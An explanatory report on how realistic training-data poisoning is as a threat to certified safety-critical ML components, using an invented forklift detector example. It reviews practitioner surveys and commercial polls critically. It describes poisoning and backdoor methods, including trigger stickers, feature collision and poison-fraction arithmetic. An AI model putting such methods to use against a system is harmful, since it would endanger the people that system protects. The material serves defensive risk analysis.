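# How realistic data poisoning is as a threat to industrial safety-critical machine learning

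## What is data poisoning, and what is a certified machine-learning component?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data so that the model misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models, mostly in the laboratory.

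This report concerns only machine-learning models whose failure can injure somebody. Industry has begun to use such models, for instance to detect people in the path of a driverless vehicle. A component used this way normally has to pass an assessment against a functional-safety standard before anyone may rely on it. Security researchers and safety engineers use different terms for what can go wrong with it, and judging how realistic the threat of poisoning is requires understanding both.

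### How a model gets its behaviour from data

In supervised learning, every training example pairs an input $x$, such as a photograph, with a label $y$, the answer the model should give. In the training loop described in *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, the model produces an output, a cost function measures how far that output is from the label, and the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the parameters fit the examples, and the developer hopes they also fit inputs that were not in the training data.

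The system learns its rule for what a person looks like from examples instead of having a programmer write it. If the examples are wrong, the rule is wrong too, and a reviewer will find no faulty line of code.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, distinguishes three ways to obtain a trained model: training from scratch, fine-tuning (adjusting a model that someone else has trained, using one's own data) and outsourcing all the training to a third party. A malicious third party controls the whole training process, so it can compromise the model without tampering with the data.

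### Indiscriminate poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors

Write $D$ for the clean training set and $D_p$ for the examples that the attacker has slipped in. The developer, unaware, trains on both and obtains the parameters

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p, \theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, the total of the errors that training tries to reduce. The attacker wants a $D_p$ that makes $\theta^*$ do badly on some set of inputs. The types of poisoning differ in which set that is.

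In **indiscriminate poisoning**, the attacker wants to lower the model's overall accuracy. Suppose a camera checks that an operator's hands are clear of a press, and someone swaps the labels "clear" and "not clear" on a large share of the training images. The resulting model makes errors throughout the shift, on all sorts of images.

**Targeted poisoning** aims to make a model fail on particular inputs without affecting the rest. In much of the research, the target is a single image. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one photograph of a dog that the model classifies as a parrot, while it classifies nearly every other dog correctly. This kind of attack is a poor fit for a factory, where a camera rarely sees the same image twice. Vassilev and colleagues list a more relevant type, subpopulation poisoning, which targets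 every input that shares some feature. For example, a poisoned person detector in a crane yard might work well except on workers who are kneeling.

A **backdoor** leaves normal behaviour intact and causes errors only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. The first published one, from 2017, involved traffic signs. Researchers added a yellow sticker to some training images and changed the labels, and the trained classifier then read stop signs as speed limits whenever the sticker was there. In a factory, the equivalent might be a robot cell whose detector ignores anyone wearing an armband with a certain pattern. The attacker must get the trigger into the training data and later in front of the camera. Vassilev and colleagues cite a face-recognition experiment that used ordinary objects such as sunglasses and earrings as triggers, and a bystander wearing one could set off the backdoor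 without knowing that it exists.

Real cases can fit more than one of these types. Some plants run a detector that monitors sensor signals for signs of a cyberattack, and operators often retrain it because the plant's normal readings drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can train the detector to treat a later, real attack as normal. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as availability poisoning, their term for indiscriminate poisoning. But the attacker wants one sort of event to go unnoticed, which looks much more like targeted poisoning.

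### Changing labels, changing inputs, and attacking the finished model

An attacker can alter a training example's label, its input, or both, as in the traffic-sign backdoor. An attacker who alters only the label leaves the photograph unchanged and records the wrong answer, such as "empty" for an image with a person in it. An attacker who alters only the input changes the photograph or supplies a doctored one, while the label stays as an honest labeller would write it. Researchers call this second method clean-label poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues regard it as the more realistic assumption when the attacker can't control the labels, as when anyone can submit a file to a malware database but antivirus software assigns the label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors that also change the label.

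The distinction matters in practice because labellers can usually change only the labels, while whoever records or supplies the images can usually change only the images.

Poisoning also differs from evasion, which is an attack on a finished model's inputs. Stickers on stop signs appear in the literature on both. In an evasion attack, nobody has tampered with the training, and the attacker designs a sticker to exploit a weakness the model already has. In a backdoor attack, the sticker can have any pattern, because it works only through what the attacker put in the training data. Checking the training data therefore cannot reveal that someone is preparing an evasion attack, and a report of a fooled camera does not by itself show that the model was poisoned. Model poisoning, in which someone edits the parameters or the training code directly, is also distinct from data poisoning because it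 can leave the training data unchanged.

### What a threat model contains

A claim that a model can be poisoned means little until someone states who the attacker is. Security researchers do this with a threat model, which *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) divides into three parts.

- **Knowledge**: what the attacker can see. This might include the training data, the model's parameters, or the inputs that the model will meet in service.
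- **Capability**: what the attacker can alter. For poisoning, that means which inputs or labels, and how many of them. The number of altered or added examples is the poison count, and their share of the training set is the poison fraction.
- **Goal**: what the attacker wants to happen. The usual headings are availability (the system becomes useless), integrity (it works, but gives wrong outputs where the attacker wants them) and confidentiality (secrets leak).

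A "white-box" attacker has complete knowledge, while a "black-box" attacker has little or none. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that white-box conditions often do not represent practical cases; researchers assume them to examine the worst case and stress-test defences. They also point out that some attacks succeed only if the attacker knows in advance the exact inputs that the model is meant to get wrong, an assumption earlier work had left unstated.

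### What functional safety requires

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the base standard for functional safety. Its introductory guide (IEC, 2004) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a thermal sensor that cuts the power before a motor overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects the motor against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it works without responding to any input.

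The guide's worked example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Its *safety function* is to cut power to the motor and brake the blade to a stop within one second if an operator lifts the cover by 5 mm or more. Its *safety integrity* is the likelihood that this function will work when needed, which the standard grades in four levels. The level required depends on how badly the blade could hurt someone and how often people lift the cover. A developer must specify both the function and its integrity level, then show that the whole system, from switch to brake, achieves them.

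That chain can fail for two kinds of reason. A random hardware failure, such as a relay wearing out, happens at an unpredictable time, and replacing the part fixes it. A systematic fault is a mistake introduced during specification, design or production, and every copy has it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies, repeats the IEC's definition of the resulting failure: it has a definite cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like will eliminate it. Systematic faults can stay hidden for a long time. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia includes among them design errors that make a system fail only under "some particular combination of inputs".

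A model that has learned from bad data fits this definition, and a backdoor is close to a textbook case of a fault that only a particular combination of inputs triggers. The definition doesn't consider intent, so a malicious label and a careless one produce the same kind of fault, and a safety engineer has to keep both out or contain their effects. The 2004 guide puts precautions against unauthorised people outside the scope of IEC 61508, so keeping malicious people out was, at least originally, someone else's job.

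### Certification, and why developers freeze models

A certified component is one that an assessor has checked against a functional-safety standard before use. The rules for certifying machine learning are still unsettled. ISO/IEC observed in 2024 that mature functional-safety standards did not yet deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbade it. ISO/IEC is working on a fuller specification, but *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain the worked examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026. EASA has said it will at first keep machine learning out of the most safety-critical aviation items.

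The law on machinery will soon be more definite. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) expressly states that software can be a "safety component" if it serves a safety function, its failure would endanger people, its maker sells it separately, and the machine could run without it or with an ordinary part in its place. According to a European Parliament summary, the regulation requires third-party assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and of machinery with such systems built in. The *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), from the industrial safety equipment maker Pilz, gives 20 January 2027 as the date the rules start to apply.

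"Self-evolving" would seem to describe a continually trained model, one that goes on adjusting its parameters in service. Safety assessment pushes developers hard towards the alternative, a frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed from release onwards. ISO/IEC give the reason: if a model keeps improving itself, its behaviour drifts away from the behaviour that the developer tested, and the evidence for its safety drifts out of date along with it. An assessor can vouch only for the version on the bench. (Whether freezing takes a component out of the "self-evolving" category is another matter. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, thinks it does not, on the argument that the evolution took place during training and shows itself in operation. That is one company's interpretation of the law, and a company that sells certification at that.)

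Freezing a model also limits when an attacker can poison it. The best-known real incidents involved systems that kept learning after release: Google's Gmail spam filter, the malware service VirusTotal, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users and lasted less than a day. Vassilev and colleagues note that in each case the attackers created the poisoned data after the model's release and relied on the next update to train on it. An attacker targeting a frozen model must act before release or wait for the supplier to collect new data and train the next version.

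### An invented example: the forklift

As a hypothetical example, with invented numbers, suppose a supplier builds a camera-based person detector for driverless forklifts. Its safety function is to stop the truck before it reaches anyone in its path. The supplier trains the detector on 200,000 images labelled by 40 contractors, tests it on 10,000 more, and then freezes it.

The data travels roughly as follows.

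1. Trucks with cameras record video in several customers' warehouses. Engineers select still images from the video, copy them to the supplier's storage and set 10,000 aside for testing.
2. The 200,000 training images go out to the contractors over a labelling platform. Each contractor handles 5,000 of them, drawing a box around every person or marking the image as empty.
3. A script collects the boxes and joins them to the images. To save computing time, the engineers download a network that someone else has trained on general photographs, and fine-tune it on this set.
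4. The engineers run the trained detector on the 10,000 test images, which played no part in training, and count the people it misses and the false alarms it raises.
5. If the counts are good enough, they freeze the parameters in a file. An assessor reviews the file together with the test results and the records of how the supplier made it, and every truck then receives an identical copy.

Changing an image or a label in the training data can change the detector until training ends. The detector is then frozen, so later changes have no effect until the supplier trains a new version.

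A threat model for this component might describe a single dishonest contractor who knows the labelling instructions and 5,000 of the images, but nothing about the network. The contractor can alter the labels on those images but not the images themselves, which caps the poison fraction at 2.5%. Because security categories do not match safety categories, the attacker's goal for a safety component has to include the direction of the error. A detector that constantly makes false detections of people keeps the forklift stopped, which is a serious availability failure but injures nobody. The dangerous error is missing people, which may not disrupt the warehouse's work until someone is injured.

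People disagree about whether data poisoning is a realistic threat to components like this one. Cinà and colleagues write in their overview that it is the threat companies working with machine learning fear most, and one view is that these companies are right to fear it. The other view is that the published attacks depend on access few real attackers would have. This view draws on the complaint by Grosse and colleagues that research is too generous in what it assumes attackers can do.

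## What do practitioners say about poisoning when they are asked?

The claim that companies fear data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning goes back to one set of interviews. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations about how they protect their machine-learning systems. They asked each organisation which of eleven attacks would affect it most, and ten chose poisoning.

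Six picked model stealing, where an attacker copies a model by querying it and recording the answers. Backdoors and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs) got four votes each, membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) got three, and evasion got two. Nobody picked any of the other five, which included evasion using physical objects and attacks on the supply chain.

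These votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. The paper's breakdown of the organisations by industry also adds up to 29, so one may have been counted twice. This makes little difference, because ten votes are about 35% of either total. The separate entries for poisoning and backdoors matter more, because together they could have as many as 14 votes, nearly half.

### Who the 28 organisations were, and what they had in mind

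Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity firms, five worked in healthcare and four were government bodies. Most of the others worked in fields such as banking, consulting and publishing. Kumar and colleagues note that the organisations had no "physical component like cars or drones", and suggest this as a reason physical attacks ranked low. The interviews therefore cover almost none of the companies that would build a component that can injure people, which is a serious gap.

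Kumar and colleagues, all eight of whom worked at Microsoft, also suggest that Microsoft's chatbot Tay shaped the answers. One financial technology company, which used machine learning to recommend products to its customers, said it was worried about bad recommendations "like attack on Tay". That fear is reasonable for a system that learns from its users, but it applies poorly to a person detector that is no longer being trained.

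Kumar and colleagues restricted the interviews to failures that a malicious attacker causes. The list therefore left out accidents, and an organisation that worried mostly about its own labelling mistakes had no way to say so. Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. The other 23 were presumably choosing from a list of attacks they had heard of or had just had explained to them.

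Other answers in the same interviews suggest that the worry was not very strong. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said the top threat was "spearphishing and malware on the box" and called attacks on machine learning "futuristic".

The biggest limitation is that the survey question covers only impact. Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would affect the organisation most, although they write later in the same paper that the risk from an attack depends on both its impact and its likelihood.

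### How "would affect us most" became "most feared"

Cinà and colleagues rely on these interviews when they call poisoning "the most feared threat faced today" by companies. Ten of the 28 organisations said poisoning would do the most damage, which doesn't establish that companies in general fear it most or that they face it today.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) describes the interviews in much the same way and adds that its own survey of 139 practitioners confirms the finding. (The complaint about generous threat models in the previous section comes from a later paper with the same two lead authors.) Kathrin Grosse and Battista Biggio co-wrote both this paper and the overview by Cinà and colleagues, so the two are not independent readings of the evidence. The survey is still a much better source than the interviews, but whether it confirms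 their finding depends on which of its questions one looks at.

### What 139 practitioners answered

Grosse and colleagues surveyed people who work with machine learning, using an anonymous, unpaid questionnaire. The largest groups came from healthcare (12.9%) and IT security (10.8%). Respondents could also choose manufacturing or transport, but neither is among the larger groups named in the paper. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and by messaging members of online communities, including one for users of a toolkit for testing models against attacks. The sample therefore probably leans towards people who were already interested in attacks on machine learning.

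Respondents first answered an open-ended question about the most pressing security challenges in their work with AI, before the questionnaire had mentioned any particular attack. Two researchers then tagged each answer with one or more topics. They tagged poisoning 7 times, evasion 3 times and model stealing once. They tagged ordinary security problems, such as controlling who can log in to what, 35 times.

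Another 52 tags concerned data in general. Many of these answers were vague, and a few people who wrote something like "data security" may have meant poisoning, so seven could be an undercount. But seven is a small number for an attack that supposedly worries companies the most. One respondent explained that traditional attacks also work against AI systems and still seem to be the most common.

The questionnaire then described six attacks without naming them and asked how relevant each was to the respondent's work. This time poisoning ranked first. The averages below use the paper's numerical coding of the answers, in which higher means more relevant.

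| Order in the questionnaire | Attack described | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisoning | 2.37 |
| 2 | Evasion | 1.99 |
| 3 | Backdoor | 1.76 |
| 4 | An impossible attack, invented as a check | 0.26 |
| 5 | Membership inference | 1.71 |
| 6 | Model stealing | 1.71 |

Grosse and colleagues could not randomise the order of the attacks, so every respondent rated them in the same order. The ratings never rise from one question to the next, except for an invented attack included to see whether people would rate anything as relevant. In an appendix, Grosse and colleagues say they assume poisoning scored higher because respondents got tired as they went on. The one alternative they offer is that poisoning really is the most feared threat, as Kumar and colleagues found.

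This makes the confirmation circular. The survey supports the interviews only if question order did not produce the result, and the authors think it might not have because of the interviews. The ratings are compatible with poisoning being the top concern, but they would look much the same if respondents had been losing patience as the survey went on.

The order effect also makes it hard to interpret a comparison that would be useful for safety components. Backdoors scored well below poisoning in general, which might mean that practitioners think backdoors are far-fetched, but might equally be because they were presented third.

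#### Why people called poisoning relevant or irrelevant

The reasons people gave are more informative than the ratings. Sixty-nine people explained why poisoning was relevant to them, and fifty-one explained why it was not.

Among those who thought poisoning was relevant, the most common reason (10 tags) was that it fitted their application. One person who used AI for security pointed out that tampering with the training data would be a good way for an attacker to get past it. Others mentioned the effect on the model's performance, wrong decisions based on its outputs, or financial loss. Five thought a credible attacker existed, for instance because many users contributed data.

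Grosse and colleagues tagged nine answers "impact on safety", but they use "safety" for failures that happen without an attacker, so the tag is not directly relevant to machinery. They have a separate tag for harm to people, and they do not list such harm among the reasons given for worrying about poisoning.

Practitioners who thought poisoning irrelevant most often said that nobody outside the organisation could reach the data (14 tags). Nine said it did not apply to their use of machine learning. Eight doubted that an attacker existed, including one who wrote that no actor "would be sufficiently motivated to attempt it". Five relied on people checking the data and another five on some other defence.

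These answers sound a lot like the researchers' dispute about realistic attacks. The two groups of respondents may not even disagree, since a company that trains on files from strangers and a company that runs its own clinical studies can both be right about their own data. (They can also both be wrong. The survey records what people believe about access to their data, and nobody checked.)

#### What people expected and what had happened to them

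One question did cover likelihood, but for attacks on AI systems in general. About 17% of respondents rated their risk of becoming a victim in the next 12 months as high or very high, while half rated it low or very low. So the respondents who gave poisoning the highest rating for relevance did not, on the whole, expect an attack of any kind.

The questionnaire also asked whether anyone had ever circumvented the respondent's AI systems. It asked the 24 people who said yes to describe the worst case.

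- Nine gave no usable detail.
- Six described data breaches.
- Four described ordinary attacks, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- Three described evasion.
- Two described poisoning.

One of the two poisoning reports is too vague to assess, and the other is about labellers who sabotaged their own work. Another respondent, answering a different question, mentioned a problem that resembled poisoning but turned out to be caused by a badly configured filter.

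In two of the three evasion reports, image-recognition errors led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths. These were the only incidents in the survey that clearly resembled a safety component failing, and both respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

#### Does knowing more make people worry more?

People who said they knew about attacks on machine learning rated poisoning at 2.88 on average, against 2.17 for everyone else. These experts may recognize a real danger, but they presumably learned about poisoning from the research literature, where the attacks usually work, and people who were already worried had more reason to study it. Grosse and colleagues call the relationship a chicken-and-egg problem. The experts were no more likely than the others to have experienced an attack, which is weak evidence against the idea that they worry because they have seen more attacks.

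### A smaller and more recent survey

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They recruited participants through posters at a 2023 cybersecurity conference and through a message board for alumni of their own university, Carnegie Mellon. Eight participants had worked with neural networks. When asked about attacks on such networks, five of those eight picked poisoning, two picked evasion and one picked reverse engineering.

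The question was which statements "could be true" of a neural network, so although poisoning appears to rank first again, the five people were saying only that it is possible, which hardly anyone disputes. When Kakkad and colleagues asked what vulnerabilities people had actually come across in their projects, they sorted the answers into privacy, information security, embedded systems and feature extraction, with no category for poisoning.

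Kakkad and colleagues also report that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, which would fit what Grosse and colleagues found. However, according to the numbering in their appendix, the question they used to measure concern was whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem". Either the appendix numbers the questions wrongly or the result doesn't measure concern about attacks. The result comes from only 12 people, so it is weak evidence either way.

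None of these studies set out to survey the engineers who would build something like the forklift detector. A search of preprints posted since the start of 2025 for surveys of automotive, rail, aviation or medical-device engineers found nothing closer than the study by Kakkad and colleagues. Such surveys may exist elsewhere, and a carmaker could easily have polled its own staff without publishing the results. But the opinions usually cited in this debate come from people in other lines of work.

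### Polls that find poisoning everywhere

In contrast, some commercial polls suggest that poisoning is common. In September 2025, IO (2025), a company that sells compliance software, announced that 26% of organisations in the UK and the US had suffered AI data poisoning in the past year. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reported the poll and noted that people had previously thought such attacks "more theoretical than widespread". If the figure is even roughly right, the sceptics greatly underestimate how common poisoning is.

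The polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,001 cybersecurity and information security managers, 2,000 of them in the UK, during July and August 2025. IO paid for the poll, and its chief executive used the press release to recommend frameworks such as ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI that IO's product supports. This commercial interest is a reason to examine how the poll arrived at its number, though it does not make the poll wrong.

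*The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) gives the full results. Managers selected the types of security incident their business had experienced in the last 12 months, and data poisoning was one of the options. IO's press release describes poisoning as hackers corrupting the data that trains AI systems. The printed question doesn't include this explanation, so each manager had to interpret the term. Someone could have ticked the box because a chatbot picked up a bad document or a dataset turned out to be full of errors.

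The 26% for poisoning is hard to accept alongside 19% for ransomware and 30% for phishing. Poisoning is difficult to notice, unlike ransomware, where the attackers demand money. It can also affect only organisations that train or fine-tune a model, or have someone else do so. For the figure to be right, a quarter of these organisations would have to be exposed to poisoning, suffer an attack and then recognise it.

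Muncaster also reports that 71% of respondents said their organisation had been fined over data protection within the past year. Such fines would have to be routine for that to be true, which is very hard to believe. The simplest explanation is that many respondents ticked boxes too readily, and there is no reason to think they were more careful when answering about poisoning.

Cisco (2025), which sells network security products, gives an even higher figure of 38% for "data poisoning attempts" in its annual Cybersecurity Readiness Index, though an attempt need not have altered any model. Cisco also reports that 86% of companies had an AI-related security incident in the past 12 months, while only 45% felt they had the resources and expertise to assess the security of their AI comprehensively. Detecting poisoning attempts is one of the harder parts of such an assessment, so at least some of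 the companies that reported attempts may not have been in a position to know whether they had occurred.

Polls of this kind also give different results where their questions overlap. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025, and 62% said their organisation had experienced a deepfake attack in the last 12 months. In IO's poll a few months later, the figure was 20%. The samples and wording differed, and if such differences can triple the figure for deepfakes, which are at least a familiar idea, the figures for poisoning could be off by just as much.

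Grosse and colleagues asked people who reported an attack what had happened, which the surveys behind the headline figures did not do. Of their 139 respondents, 24 reported an attack, but two, or 1.4% of all respondents, described poisoning. Even if all nine people who gave no details had experienced poisoning, the total would be 11, or about 8%. At IO's rate it would be 36, even though IO asked about a single year and Grosse and colleagues set no time limit.

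An increase since 2022 is plausible because far more companies use AI now. Security managers may also hear of incidents that developers don't. But an eighteenfold increase would need stronger evidence than survey answers.

Even careful self-reports can miss poisoning, because the victim of a well-made backdoor may never find out. The two cases in 139 show that few people had a case they could describe, but they are therefore not an upper bound on how often poisoning happens.

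### What nine security agencies wrote about industrial plant

Security agencies see incidents that companies do not publish. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA's counterparts in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment in places like power stations and water treatment works, so the guidance is much closer to this report's subject than a survey of banks and software firms.

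The first of the ten risks in the guidance's table is cybersecurity, meaning that someone could manipulate an AI system's data, models or software to produce wrong outcomes or get around safety measures. Poisoning would belong here, but the agencies' example of an AI-specific attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a language model reads.

In a separate row on data quality, the agencies explain that good sensor data is difficult to collect, especially from equipment spread over many sites, and that poor data can reduce safety. This row mentions attackers only because they could steal plant data that has been gathered in one place and use it to plan a more precise attack on the equipment. A third row covers model drift, where a model becomes less accurate because the plant has changed since training.

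Further on, the agencies mention poisoning by name, telling operators to protect their data from "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning", which covers both sabotage and accidents. They also advise operators to keep their threat models up to date with attacks on AI, and give poisoning as one of two examples.

The agencies want poisoning included in a threat model, but they do not single it out as the main danger. The NSA's press release (2025) lists six key mitigations, including thorough testing, keeping a human involved in critical decisions, and fail-safe mechanisms. None mentions poisoning, and most would help against a bad model regardless of what made it bad.

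The guidance is limited as evidence because the agencies do not rank the ten risks or give a probability for any of them, and they say the list is incomplete. They also wrote it for infrastructure owners and operators, who often buy AI from a supplier and never see its training data. A supplier of certified components might need a different list.

### What a ranking of worries says about likelihood

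A threat can top a ranking while being very unlikely. Suppose the forklift supplier puts the chance of someone poisoning its training data at 1 in 10,000 per year, and the cost of the resulting injuries, recall and lawsuits at €50 million. It puts the chance of a competitor stealing its model at 1 in 100, and the cost at €200,000. The expected loss is €5,000 a year from poisoning and €2,000 a year from theft. Poisoning comes first, and it would come first by an even wider margin if the question were about impact alone. Yet the supplier thinks theft is a hundred times more likely. (The numbers are invented.)

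Someone might answer that the rankings are still evidence of a sort, since practitioners know their own systems and would hardly choose poisoning for no reason. How strong this evidence is depends on how differently they would have answered if poisoning were rare. Let $R$ be the result that poisoning comes top. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{common} \mid R)}{P(\text{rare} \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid \text{common})}{P(R \mid \text{rare})} \times \frac{P(\text{common})}{P(\text{rare})}.$$

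The survey should change someone's mind only to the extent that the middle fraction differs from 1. In the interviews by Kumar and colleagues, most organisations had little working knowledge of the attacks, at least one had Tay in mind, and the question was about impact, so poisoning could easily have come top whether it was common or rare. The fraction is probably a little above 1, because organisations that had suffered poisoning would have been more likely to choose it, but there is no good reason to think it is large.

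Unprompted mentions and described incidents are better evidence, because there would have been more of them if poisoning were common. If a quarter of companies noticed poisoning every year, more than 7 of the well over a hundred tags should have concerned it, and more than two people should have described an incident. These results count against the idea that practitioners often encounter poisoning. They are much weaker evidence about attacks that nobody notices, and almost no evidence about safety components, whose makers are barely represented.

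The most useful part of the surveys may be the reasons people gave for not worrying about poisoning because, unlike a ranking, they can be checked. If someone says "nobody outside can reach our data," an auditor could find out whether that is true of their company.

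## Do published attacks assume access that real attackers lack?

Practitioners who dismiss poisoning most often say that outsiders can't reach their data. Some security researchers make a similar criticism of their own field. Cinà and colleagues titled one part of their survey "Unrealistic Threat Models", and in their shorter overview they put impractical threat models first among the open problems.

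Critics object to four advantages that researchers tend to give the attacker: control of a large share of the training data, the ability to change existing records, knowledge of the model, and knowledge of the exact inputs the model will receive in service. Few attacks need all four, and the three types of poisoning need different ones.

| Does the attacker need... | Indiscriminate poisoning | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor |
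|---|---|---|---|
| a large share of the data? | Usually, against neural networks | No | No, though many papers use one |
| to change existing records? | Only to alter nearly every example | No, adding can be enough | No, adding can be enough |
| to know the model? | For optimised attacks, but not for swapping labels | Usually, if the target is a single image | Hardly at all, for a simple visible trigger |
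| to know the exact input? | No | For a single image, but not for a subpopulation | No, but the trigger has to be in the input |

### Control of a large share of the data

This objection is strongest against indiscriminate poisoning of neural networks. Cinà and colleagues highlight two attacks that lower a network's accuracy while changing each image so slightly that its label still looks right. Because the changes are so slight, the attacker has to alter almost the whole training set. Cinà and colleagues find it unsurprising that poisoning works for someone who controls most of the data.

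Swapping labels is cruder and has a similar problem, because the attacker needs many wrong labels, which look suspicious. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) found that such attacks are weak against deep networks and often fail. It presents a stronger attack that adds only a small portion of poisoned images, but the attacker has to know the training data, the model and the training procedure, which is also a generous assumption.

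Indiscriminate poisoning is probably the least worrying type for a safety component, because ordinary testing is most likely to catch a detector that has become worse at everything.

### Changing records or adding them

Lu and colleagues distinguish attackers who add new examples from attackers who change existing ones. They argue that an attacker who hasn't broken into the developer's database can normally only add examples, for instance by putting images on the web and waiting for someone to collect them. They consider changing existing data less realistic.

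The two also differ in how much work they take. With $N$ clean examples, an attacker who wants a poison fraction $p$ has to change $pN$ of them, or else add

$$k = \frac{pN}{1-p}$$

new ones. For the forklift supplier's 200,000 training images, a poison fraction of 10% means changing 20,000 images or adding about 22,000. At 30% it means changing 60,000 or adding about 86,000. No number of additions ever reaches 100%, so attacks that alter the whole training set are impossible by injection alone. (Changing an example also removes a clean one, which injection does not.)

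Altering all the training data is a natural assumption in one setting. People who publish their own photographs may want to stop others from training on them, and can alter every photograph before posting it. Lu and colleagues point out that the assumption suits this purpose better than sabotage. One of the two attacks that Cinà and colleagues criticise comes from this line of work, so its threat model is reasonable for protecting photographs, though odd for an attacker.

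Lu and colleagues' ranking of the two powers makes sense for a developer who collects data from the web, but in a closed industrial project the order can easily be reversed. A stranger has no obvious way to upload an image into the forklift supplier's training set, whereas each of the 40 contractors writes labels into the supplier's records all day without breaking into anything.

### Knowledge of the model

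A method called feature collision shows why targeted attacks so often assume that the attacker knows the model. An image classifier has two parts: a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final layer, which picks a class from those numbers. Suppose the attacker wants the model to misclassify an image $z$. The attacker takes an image $x$ from another class and looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

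$$\lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(z) \rVert^2.$$

The doctored image $x+\delta$ still looks like $x$, so an honest labeller gives it the label of $x$. But its numbers are almost the same as those of $z$, so a final layer trained on it tends to give $z$ the label of $x$ too.

The attacker can't calculate any of this without $\phi$ or a good substitute. Cinà and colleagues report that the method is less effective when the attacker has only a substitute, and fails altogether if training changes $\phi$. Later attacks partly compensate by using doctored images designed against several networks at once.

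Researchers disagree about how much an attacker loses by working from a substitute. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, refer to a "severe performance drop" for targeted attacks. Cinà and colleagues cite work in which attacks designed on a substitute carried over to the real target with high probability under mild conditions. Some of the disagreement may arise because their examples of success include logistic classifiers, which are far simpler than neural networks.

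Fine-tuning makes the assumption more plausible than it sounds. The forklift supplier starts from a network that anyone can download. If the engineers leave its feature extractor $\phi$ unchanged and train only the final layer, an attacker who guesses which network they chose can download $\phi$ too.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to simple backdoors, like the yellow sticker on the stop signs. Cinà and colleagues say that such an attack requires "virtually no knowledge about the target model" and consider it relevant in practice for that reason. But a person looking through the images can see the pattern, and hiding it takes much more computation.

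### Knowledge of the exact test inputs

Feature collision also requires the attacker to have $z$, the image they want the model to get wrong. Cinà and colleagues note that two well-known targeted attacks were designed and scored on the same test images, so the attacks may not work if those images change even slightly. In a warehouse, an attacker can't know the lighting or the camera angle in advance.

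This objection does not apply to subpopulation attacks, which do not depend on a particular image. Their designers test them on images that they did not use to design the attack. However, these attacks work better on some groups than on others. A backdoor does not need a particular image either, but its trigger must still work when a camera captures it. According to Cinà and colleagues, most researchers insert the trigger digitally, so it reaches the model almost unaltered, and only a few have tested triggers under different lighting or camera angles.

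Even an attacker who knows the exact target image can fail. Xu and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the data, the model and the target. By altering 1% of the training images, they tried to make the model misclassify each of 100 plane photographs as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 attacks worked in every training run, while 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

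Much of the difference came from how reliably an unpoisoned model recognised the photograph. Xu and colleagues trained 100 unpoisoned models and recorded how often they classified each photograph correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the most reliably recognised planes and 94% of the time on the least reliably recognised. Poisoning therefore worked best on images that the model often got wrong anyway. If the same holds for person detectors, a worker in plain view is a harder target than a worker partly hidden behind a pallet.

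That condition is doubtful. For dogs, attacks succeeded 96% of the time even on reliably recognised photographs. The pattern also failed to hold on a dataset with 200 classes, which Xu and colleagues attribute to too few training images per class.

### Access to any training data at all

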